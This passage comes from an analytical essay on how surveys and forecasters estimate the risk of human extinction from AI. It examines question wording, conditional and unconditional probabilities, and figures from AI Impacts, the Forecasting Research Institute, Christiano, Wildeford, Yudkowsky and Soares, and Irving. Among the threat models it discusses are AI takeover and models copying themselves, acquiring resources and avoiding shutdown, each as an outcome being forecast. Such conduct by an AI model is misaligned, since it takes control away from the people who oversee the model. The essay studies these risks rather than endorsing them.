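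Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily contradicted himself. But if all the researchers had consistent beliefs and read the questions literally, the results should not have come out this way. One explanation is that people tend to find a specific story more believable than a vague one, even when the vague one includes it. Another is that some respondents read the control question as conditional and estimated how likely extinction would be if humans couldn't control advanced AI. Those estimates would naturally be higher.

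The HLMI question has a similar problem, and here the same people answered both questions. If a catastrophe requires HLMI, and extinction and disempowerment both count as "extremely bad", the probability given HLMI can't be lower than the unconditional one. But the 2023 means are 9% given HLMI and 16.2% on the undated question.

AI that falls short of HLMI could be dangerous too, but this can hardly explain the whole gap. Someone who believed both averages and gave HLMI an 80% chance of ever arriving would get 80% × 9% = 7.2 points of her total risk from futures with HLMI. The remaining 9 points would have to come from the 20% of futures without it, so she would have to put the chance of catastrophe in those futures at 45%, five times the risk in futures with HLMI.

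Some respondents may also think that humanity could lose power to AI without an extremely bad result, but the question format probably matters more. Someone who has to divide 100% among five outcomes, four of them not catastrophic, may assign less to the worst than someone asked only about the worst. Grace and colleagues stress how close the medians are, and suggest that most of the "extremely bad" probability may refer to extinction or disempowerment. The medians support that, but the means differ, so the questions are not interchangeable.

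The researchers' forecasts of when AI will arrive also depend on the wording. AI Impacts asks some respondents when HLMI will be feasible, meaning that machines could outdo people at every task, and asks others when machines could outdo people at every occupation. Although the two questions sound almost the same, in 2023 the combined forecasts reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations.

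This makes it hard to turn the HLMI question's 9% into an unconditional probability for a given year. The result would depend on which arrival forecast the 9% is multiplied by, and the question also has no deadline for the bad outcome.

Grace and colleagues describe a more extreme case from other researchers' work, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was worded. The estimates were much lower when respondents first saw the odds of some other unlikely events. The effect may be smaller for AI researchers, who are more used to numbers. Researchers who had thought more about AI risk also gave higher estimates, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that more context wouldn't drastically lower the answers.

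### The December 2024 survey

For the newest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues used for the 2023 survey. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, AI Impacts received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

On the undated question, the median rose from 5% in 2023 to 10%, and the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubled median makes the change look larger than it was. Many respondents choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other when the share answering 10% or more passes one half. That share was already above 41% in 2023, so a modest shift in opinion was enough to double the median.

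Portfolio also gives figures for all three extinction questions combined. Among 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2%, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The Czech technology site Smartmania reports a mean of 18% and a median of 10% for the same 1,489 answers in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, but presents them as answers to a single question.

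The quartiles quoted for this survey are 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the answers were 25% or higher. The upper two quartiles match the combined answers. They could also come from the undated question alone, which has the same median of 10%. They are unlikely to come from the HLMI question unless opinion changed a great deal in a year, because only one in ten respondents to that question answered 25% or more in 2023.

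If the quartiles are for the combined answers, they mix estimates for the next hundred years with estimates for all time. In 2023 the choice of time horizon made only a small difference to the mean, so the mixture is probably not very misleading, but it doesn't give a probability for 2100 or any other date.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The claim that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction has rested on different questions in different years.

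The claim about "half of AI researchers" matched the 2022 control question, whose median answer was 10%. That question had 162 respondents, so "half" meant about 80 people. The whole survey had 738 respondents, and it is easy to quote that number by mistake. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) does this with another 2022 result, attributing the HLMI question's median of 5% to 738 experts when 559 had answered it. The HLMI question also came close to supporting the claim, since 48% of its respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

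In 2023 the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 37.8% on the HLMI question to 51.4%. The higher figure must come from the control question, because a share above half means the median is at least 10%, and no other question had a median that high. So the "half" was about 340 of 661 people. Fewer than half of those who answered the undated question gave 10% or more.

The 2024 results support the claim better. The median answer to the undated question is now 10%, and about 760 people, or 51% of the 1,489 combined respondents, gave an answer of 10% or higher.

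The usual wording still omits "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so a researcher who expects AI to rule over living humans is reported as expecting everyone to die. When the claim relies on the 2022 or 2023 survey, the wording also omits the cause, since those respondents were asked about a failure to control AI. The control and undated questions set no time limit, so the researchers were answering for all time, but a listener who hears "a 10% chance of extinction" may well imagine it happening within a few decades.

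People drop the condition when they quote the HLMI question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a paper on another survey of AI experts, says that roughly 40% of AI Impacts' respondents saw a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes from AI progress". If this is the HLMI question's 38%, as seems likely, those respondents were told to assume that HLMI would exist. "More than 10%" is also wrong, because the count includes everyone who said exactly 10%, a common answer. Grace and colleagues once make the same mistake in their own text.

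News reports have mixed the questions in other ways. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens with a 5% chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". The 5% is the median for the undated question, but the loss of control comes from the control question, whose median was 10%. TIME correctly reported that a majority of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes", which was true of all four questions.

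### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the 2023 survey, and about 10% took the next one. People who worry about AI might be more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about its future, which would make the estimated probabilities of catastrophe too high.

Grace gives several reasons in the FAQ to think this effect is small. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. The best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part because they feared extinction, and their median was also 5%. This is good evidence that activists didn't produce the overall median, but weaker evidence about the mean, which depends much more on the minority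 who gave very high answers.

Portfolio reports that the surveys probably underrepresent researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on for its sample.

Critics have also objected to the question itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* faults its framing. In the FAQ, Grace addresses the related worry that people who aren't used to probabilities say 5% when they mean something far smaller. She thinks the forecasts should count as rough estimates, mainly useful for disproving the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

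Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about problems that already exist.

Other researchers have since reused the undated question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave an average answer of 50.5% before the event, compared with the AI researchers' 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend and partly to changes in the question, including a bracketed note containing the word "unimpeded". If "unimpeded" meant that nobody restrains AI development, the audience was estimating a conditional probability, while the researchers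 were estimating an unconditional one.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the original question. The 10% in the title is twice the researchers' 2023 median and the same as their 2024 median. Kauk doesn't treat the models' answers as independent judgements, because the answers probably reflect training data that includes published polls of experts.

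## Forecasts for 2100 and for the next thousand years

AI Impacts never asked the same researcher about both the next hundred years and all time. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, what harm AI would do by 2100, by 2200 and by 3023. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was more than a hundred times the sceptics'. For a bad outcome from AI within a thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. The second question covered a longer period and also counted much milder disasters, and both changes brought the groups closer together.

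### The 2022 tournament

The 2023 study followed up on a disagreement from the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on particular risks. The tournament had 59 questions, and participants could win money for persuasive arguments, accurate forecasts of nearer events, and accurate guesses of what others would forecast.

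In the tournament, "catastrophe" meant an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The median unconditional probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters. For extinction, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The experts' figure for extinction is close to the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe, so a reader who confuses the two events could miss the disagreement or think it several times larger than it is. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander compared the tournament's extinction forecasts with Ord's estimate of one in six, which covers more than extinction.

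*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups argued for four months and neither materially changed the other's views. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, thought the organisers had spread the discussion over too many questions. He also noticed no experts with substantial knowledge of machine learning among the people he dealt with. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

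Doubt that AGI would arrive explains only part of the superforecasters' low figure. In the months after the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, and their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. That is still only a third of the experts' 3%, which doesn't assume AGI. A forecaster who held both of the superforecasters' medians could give AGI by 2070 at most a 38% chance, since a higher chance multiplied by 1% would exceed 0.38%.

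The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave 6% on the same assumption, but their question covered a wider event and ran until 2200.

Track records don't settle which group to believe. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* also reports no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Even reaching 2100 without extinction may not help much. The experts gave that outcome a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%, so it would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03.

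### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers thought the tournament had failed to produce agreement because participants hadn't engaged with one another's arguments for long enough. To test this, the institute ran an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which people who disagreed worked together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

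The institute chose the participants because they disagreed. In the tournament, all eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) had put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1%. The institute expected the eleven concerned participants to put the probability of an AI catastrophe above 10%. It found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through the wider effective altruism community. The gap between the two medians therefore doesn't measure how much superforecasters and AI researchers disagree in general.

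Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. They also argued on an online forum, and the sceptics read essays on AI risk and questioned specialists. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31 hours.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
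| Sceptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001–3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4–65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

The sceptics' median rose slightly while their mean fell, so the group had no clear direction. Among the concerned participants, six lowered their forecasts and nobody raised one. Three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4, which had come out shortly before the project began. One of these three halved a forecast of 60%. They hadn't necessarily become less worried about the technology, but they now expected a better response to it, which the question left open. (The institute's later study of biological risk asked about named safeguards directly.)

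Another participant lowered the forecast by moving some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. This was possible because the study defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as either human extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100 that kept the population below a million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled billions of people in a working economy would not count, although Bostrom and Ord could both call it an existential catastrophe. The concerned group's probability of an existential catastrophe in Bostrom and Ord's sense was therefore probably above 20%.

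The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. For each one, they gave the probability that it would happen and their probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The institute then used the law of total probability to calculate their probability of catastrophe if the event didn't happen. It asked participants to revise answers that contradicted each other, and only six of 647 sets of forecasts stayed inconsistent.

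The most useful event for bringing the groups together concerned METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One concerned participant, under the alias Yael, gave this a 31.5% chance. Yael's probability of existential catastrophe was 30.5% if it happened and 19.4% if it didn't:

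31.5% × 30.5% + 68.5% × 19.4% ≈ 22.9%

A sceptic under the alias Blake started at about 0.2% and would have barely changed that estimate either way. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between these two from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of the expected narrowing comes from the concerned participants, who would lower their estimates if the abilities didn't appear.

A sceptic's low probability limits how much they can expect new evidence to change it. A person's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one. Someone who now says 0.1% should therefore think there is at most a 10% chance that the evidence from 2030 will raise their probability to 1% or more. Expecting only small changes doesn't show that a sceptic is unwilling to learn.

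Rosenberg and colleagues found that each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well, and they take this as moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the concerned group's first argument, that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was that extinction requires many things to go wrong. Soares had likewise criticised Carlsmith for listing only the conditions for catastrophe.

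### The thousand-year question

At a participant's suggestion, the institute also asked about a wider set of outcomes over a longer period. Six outcomes counted as bad. Three were extinction through human misuse of AI, through an AI's intentional actions, and through an accident caused by an AI. The fourth was a 50% fall in the human population through misuse or misalignment. The last two were falls in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, one through misuse and the other through misalignment or accidents.

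| Median forecast, 2023 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| At least one of the six bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| At least one between 2100 and 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| At least one between 2200 and 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The headline totals of 40% and 30% come from the last row. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, because medians from separate questions needn't add up to the median for the total. Any figure from 30% to 40% is therefore a reasonable total for the sceptics, and the ten-point difference between the groups may not exist.

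The first two rows show how the choice of event affects the forecasts for 2100. The concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe, 32 times for the deaths of most people, and less than five times for the six bad outcomes. Widening the event therefore closed most of the gap, measured as a ratio. Extending the horizon to 2200 gives totals of about 38% for the concerned group and 20% for the sceptics, and by 3023 the groups are roughly level.

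The two groups' thousand-year forecasts are similar partly because the groups are worried about different outcomes. For 2100, the concerned group's medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5%, nearly half of their 35% total for catastrophe. The sceptics' add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6% total. The sceptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group to misuse of AI making people miserable by 2100, at 4% against 2%.

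The wider event and existential catastrophe could also each happen without the other. If the population halved and then recovered, that would count as a bad outcome but needn't be an existential catastrophe. If AI took control and left people comfortable, humanity might have lost most of its potential without any of the six outcomes happening. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter from a careers-advice organisation, says that some sceptics see "a real chance of a catastrophe in the next 1,000 years". That is fair in ordinary English, but a reader who knows the tournament's definition of catastrophe could take it to mean mass death, even though an outcome in which nobody died could count.

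### How much of the gap is about timing

The two groups gave similar chances that powerful AI will be developed by 2100, with a median of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Assuming that an existential catastrophe from AI requires powerful AI, dividing each group's probability of such a catastrophe by its chance of powerful AI gives 23% for the concerned group and 0.13% for the sceptics. Conditioning on powerful AI therefore leaves the gap between the groups almost unchanged.

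The two groups disagreed about when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the eleven sceptics answering "never". Some participants didn't regard this change as necessarily bad. The sceptics expected a long delay because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and people might decide not to use powerful AI widely or find it too expensive. They gave a 20.4% chance that somebody would develop powerful AI by 2100 but that it wouldn't be widely used, compared with the concerned group's 4%.

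This delay could account for much of the gap, but the study asked for a date, not for the chance of displacement by 2100. Suppose a catastrophe requires AI to have displaced humans, and the concerned group gives displacement a 90% chance by 2100. Their 20% chance of catastrophe then implies a 22% chance given displacement. If the sceptics gave displacement by 2100 a 5% chance, their 0.12% would imply a 2.4% chance of catastrophe given displacement. Timing would then explain an eighteenfold difference between the groups, and views on how dangerous such AI is would explain the remaining ninefold difference. If the sceptics gave displacement only a 1% chance, their chance of catastrophe given displacement would be 12%, and timing would explain nearly all of the gap.

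The sceptics' arguments about missing breakthroughs, slow adoption and weak robots are reasons to expect the danger later. One sceptic, under the alias James, said his view would be "substantially different" for the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century. Some of the sceptics' other arguments would apply equally well in 2500. They thought that only a small share of the goals an AI might have would call for killing everyone, that some people would be very hard to reach, and that training on human data would probably give AI human values. The concerned group replied that an AI with almost any goal would have a use for the resources people live on, and might see people as a threat to its control of those resources.

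Gus, another sceptic, thought there was a 15% chance that a superintelligent AI would seek human extinction, which he expected other sceptics to find high. He put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at only 0.5%, which also allows for the possibilities that superintelligence doesn't arrive this century and that an AI tries to kill everyone but fails.

Agreeing on evidence of powerful AI wouldn't necessarily bring the groups together either. The institute asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070. The median forecast was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. If such growth did happen, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about existential catastrophe by 2100, eight would become less worried, and four wouldn't change their view.

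Vincent, a concerned participant, thought existential catastrophe 60% likely with explosive growth and about 14% likely without it, because AI that could transform the economy would also be powerful enough to do great harm. Stella, also a concerned participant, thought it 1% likely with explosive growth and about 20% likely without it. The question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so she took explosive growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful systems. A probability "given transformative AI" can therefore be higher or lower than the unconditional one, depending on whether the definition of transformative AI includes some success at controlling it.

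### A date that assumes AGI arrives

In 2026 the institute published a conditional forecast along with the probability of its condition. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the survey of 20 April to 11 May that year, the institute asked how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in which year this would happen if it did.

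For these forecasts, AGI meant a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI exists. Conditional on agreement by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

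The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. To get the unconditional chance by 2050, we multiply:

80% × 50% = 40%

In the same way, the unconditional chance is about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (50 ÷ 80), around 2057 if the conditional chance grows evenly between 2050 and 2065. The institute's heading for these results gives 2050 as the median forecast and leaves out the condition. A reader would naturally conclude that the median expert thinks AGI is more likely than not by 2050, when the figures imply a chance of about 40%.

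The 40% is approximate because it is the product of two group medians. For example, three experts might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 40%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 30% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' unconditional probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 85.5%, 24% and 20%, with a median of 24%. The product would equal the median unconditional probability if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions. People who are confident that AGI will come probably also tend to expect it sooner, so 40% is unlikely to be far off, but confirming that would require the individual answers.

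The question is also partly about the panel's judgement, since most members might not agree that AGI exists until years after it does, or might agree too early. Readers had already found an error involving a question that asked people to predict the panel's judgement in *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the panel, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised the post. None of these figures is a probability of catastrophe. Multiplying the 40% by the 23% from the 2023 study would combine forecasts from different people, with different definitions of AI and different time horizons.

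### When 2100 is a useful cut-off

The year 2100 is a good cutoff for the concerned group's forecasts, because about nine tenths of their probability of a bad outcome falls before then and the following nine centuries add only about four percentage points. The 2100 figure also matters to anyone deciding how urgently to act, because a danger expected in 2150 leaves far more time for research and regulation than one expected in 2045. The groups disagree about urgency, which a thousand-year total alone would not show.

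The same 2100 cut-off removes about four fifths of the sceptics' probability. Although the group's figure was only 0.12%, several of them called their own forecasts worryingly high, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Two people who agree on what AI will eventually do to humanity could give probabilities for 2100 that differ by a factor of a hundred if one expects it to happen in 2060 and the other in 2300.

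A cut-off can also exclude a disaster that is already under way. Blake asked why an AI that could live forever would hurry, when it might reduce the human population slowly over many generations. An extinction that began in 2090 and ended in 2200 would not count as extinction by 2100, though Ord might still include it because he dates a catastrophe to the point of no return.

Nobody has a record of forecasting over such long horizons. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, most evidence on this kind of forecasting comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. On some types of question, experts have done better than simple extrapolation at 25 years, though their forecasts were much less accurate than at two. Gus thought long-term forecasts like these were "very unreliable", and that applies more strongly to 3023 than to 2100. Extending the forecast from 2100 to 2200 would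 capture about half of the sceptics' total, with much less guesswork than forecasting the full thousand years.

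## Estimates that assume advanced AI has been built

A forecaster can avoid guessing when advanced AI will arrive by estimating the risk over a period that begins when it is built. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, did this in *My views on “doom”*, a short post from April 2023. People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and he answered several versions of the question because the answers differ.

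### Christiano's ten-year clock

| Outcome | Probability | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% mass death without a takeover, 15% everything else |

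Christiano uses "powerful AI" to mean AI that makes human labour obsolete, and "most humans" to mean more than half. The final 15% covers ways of ruining the future without a takeover or mass death, such as humanity going crazy during a period of very fast change. The three rows overlap, so they can't be added up. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* shows how they fit together in diagrams.

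Dividing Christiano's 11% by his 22% gives 50%, which may understate the share of takeovers he expects to kill most people. A reader pointed out that the 11% counts only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% has no deadline. Christiano replied that nearly all of his takeover probability falls within the ten years, but a takeover in year nine could still kill most people in year twelve. If such late deaths added 3 percentage points, the share would be 14 ÷ 22, or 64%.

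Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made vague forecasts testable by tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. The deadlines in Christiano's last two rows are counted from when AI makes human labour obsolete, not from a calendar date. That suits a step risk, where the danger comes with the arrival of the technology, because a forecaster can say how dangerous the step is without knowing when anyone will take it. The drawback is that the countdown might never start, or people might dispute when it started, since human labour probably won't become obsolete overnight.

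To turn the 46% into a forecast for a particular year, we need probabilities for when powerful AI will arrive. Suppose the danger is the same whenever it arrives, and a forecaster gives powerful AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 60% chance by 2050. The 46% covers the ten years after arrival, so it applies in full by 2050 only if AI arrives by 2040. The chance that humanity ruins its future this way by 2050 is therefore at least 40% × 46%, or about 18%, and at most 60% × 46%, or about 28%.

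It is somewhat unclear whether Christiano's 20% and 46% assume that somebody builds powerful AI. "Within 10 years of building powerful AI" could be only a deadline, in which case the 46% covers all possible futures, including those where nobody builds it, or it could also be a condition. The first reading seems more natural because the 46% includes the whole 22% for takeover, which he states without any condition, and probabilities can be added this way only if they cover the same set of futures.

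Whether the 46% is conditional on powerful AI matters little if he is nearly sure that powerful AI will come eventually. If he gave it a 90% chance of ever arriving, an unconditional 46% would imply 51% given powerful AI, while a conditional 46% would imply 41% unconditionally. Comparing either figure with a forecast for a particular year would be a bigger mistake.

In all of these estimates, Christiano accounts for the efforts he expects people to make to prevent a catastrophe. He told readers to treat the numbers as having "0.5 significant figures", because he might say 33% one day and 66% another without having learned anything new. Only the 15% estimate was closely related to his job, and he advised readers not to defer even to that one.

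Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* reports that, around the same time, he said on a podcast that there was a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead. That is consistent with the post, but another headline that spring put his estimate of "doom" at 50%.

### Wildeford's 28% and his picture of 2100

Peter Wildeford, then co-chief executive of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gave a conditional and an unconditional forecast together in 2023. He estimated that if someone produces "minimal menace AI" by the end of 2070, there is a 28% chance of an existential catastrophe attributable to it within the next 100 years. The term seems to mean AI just capable enough to pose that threat. His unconditional forecast was for the state of the world at the end of 2100.

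| State of the world at the end of 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Broadly like 2023, with no explosive economic growth and no existential disaster | 73% |
| A rogue AI controls the world | 9% |
| Good for humans, but with another moral disaster, such as the widespread abuse of digital minds | 6% |
| Aligned AI and a really great future | 5% |
| A dictatorship controls the world with the help of AI | 4% |
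| A rogue AI has driven humans extinct | 1% |
| Humans are extinct for some other reason | 2% |

Rogue AI and AI-backed dictatorship make up 9 + 4 + 1 = 14%, half of the 28%. The simplest way to reconcile the two forecasts is to assume Wildeford gave dangerous AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, because 50% × 28% = 14%. He didn't state that 50%, and it is right only if all the catastrophes he expects by 2100 come from AI built by 2070 and all the catastrophes covered by the 28% happen by 2100.

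Either assumption could be wrong. If AI built after 2070 accounted for a quarter of the 14 percentage points, the chance of dangerous AI by 2070 would be 10.5 ÷ 28, or about 38%. If instead a third of the catastrophes in the 28% came after 2100, that chance would be 75%. Someone who counted the abuse of digital minds as an existential catastrophe would have to start from 20% instead of 14%.

The 73% looks harder to reconcile with the 28%. If dangerous AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, at least 23 of every 100 futures would contain such AI and still look much like 2023 at the end of the century. This is possible, because an AI can be capable of causing a catastrophe without causing one or setting off explosive economic growth. But it means that the probability of catastrophe depends heavily on the condition chosen. Leaving out the unexplained extinctions, AI either transforms the world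 or destroys its prospects in 25 of every 100 futures, and 14 of those 25 end in catastrophe. That is 56%, twice the 28% he gives for catastrophe if dangerous AI is built.

Wildeford gives a 1% chance that a rogue AI will have driven humans extinct by 2100, and a 10% chance that one will have either done that or taken control. His P(doom) could therefore be 1%, 10%, 14% or 28%, depending on the definition. He called his views incomplete and in flux, and doubted how seriously anyone should take a forecast more than 75 years ahead.

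### "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim. "It" is artificial superintelligence, which would be more capable than AGI. "Anyone" includes even the most careful builders, and "everyone dies" means extinction, so a future in which AI rules over living humans would not fit the claim. The title includes no date or probability.

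The book's claim is narrower than its title. It predicts that everyone on Earth will die if any company or group builds artificial superintelligence using anything remotely like current techniques, based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) summarises this as superhuman AI built "with present methods", which omits the condition about understanding.

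Both conditions follow from the book's argument. The condition about current techniques is there because developers train neural networks instead of designing them part by part, and the book argues that the goals developers train for won't be the goals that matter once a system can rewrite itself. The condition about present understanding is there because engineers can't inspect such a network to see what it plans to do. The claim doesn't cover a group that had solved both problems, so Yudkowsky and Soares are not committed to the view that superintelligence will always be deadly.

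The words "anything remotely like" make the claim broad, since it would still apply after modest improvements in methods. They also make it harder to test. If somebody built a superintelligence in 2060 and humanity survived, people could disagree about whether the methods used were remotely like those of 2025.

A reader might assume that anyone who accepts the title must have a P(doom) near 100%. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 95% if people build superintelligence under the book's conditions, and 25% if they build it after understanding has improved enormously. She thinks there is a 30% chance that they build it under the book's conditions this century, a 20% chance that they build it with much better understanding, and a 50% chance that nobody builds it. Ignoring deaths after 2100, her unconditional probability is:

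30% × 95% + 20% × 25% + 50% × 0% = 33.5%

If governments then agreed on a ban she expected to last, she might lower the first two chances to 5% each. Her total would be 6%, but she would still agree with the title.

Yudkowsky's policy proposals depend on this gap between the conditional and unconditional figures. International Business Times reports that in 2023 he called for air strikes on the data centres of countries that violate limits on computing power. This would make little sense if he thought nothing could stop advanced AI from being built. Neither man is necessarily optimistic about prevention, though. In his review of Carlsmith's report, Soares put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 above 77%, with every uncertainty included, so at the time he gave little weight to the possibility that people would stop in time.

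Evidence about when superintelligence will be built has no bearing on a claim about what would happen if it were built. An objection to such a claim has to concern what the system would do. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls objecting in this way in early 2025, when he argued that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill us all. He now thinks that people who have thought properly about the risk would find his earlier arguments familiar.

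### Irving's 50%

Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a lower estimate than Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. In his TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that "we all die because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems" at about 50%. He states no condition there, but the figure he gave on the social network X that month is conditional on someone creating artificial superintelligence.

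Irving recalls concluding some years ago that the probability was somewhere between 10% and 90%, and that he couldn't be more exact. He later decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. His remarks appear in *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language report by the Ukrainian news site Glavred, which took them from the British Express.

Irving's 50% therefore reflects how little he thinks anyone knows. The middle of his range, 10% to 90%, is 50% whether we average the two probabilities or take the geometric mean of their odds. But this depends on the range being symmetrical. If the bottom end were 1% instead of 10%, the first method would give about 46% and the second about 23%. Someone who can't say anything about the middle of the range could hardly be confident about its ends, so 50% is better read as a rough summary than as a measurement.

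He also doesn't expect the chance to drop below 10% or rise above 90% before humanity either survives superintelligence or doesn't. That is easier to understand if the figure assumes superintelligence, because an unconditional probability could fall below 10% long before then if the world agreed to a lasting ban. The probability given superintelligence wouldn't change unless people used the time to make progress on safety.

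In the TIME essay, Irving argues for pausing AI development now and thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, though the deaths could come later. Harford quotes a different kind of forecast from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Someone who accepted Irving's 50%, gave superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in time to kill everyone within that decade, and expected the deaths to follow quickly would get 20% × 50% = 10%. Irving and Hubinger may therefore disagree much less than the gap between 50% and 10% suggests.

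### Colbourn's argument that doom is the default

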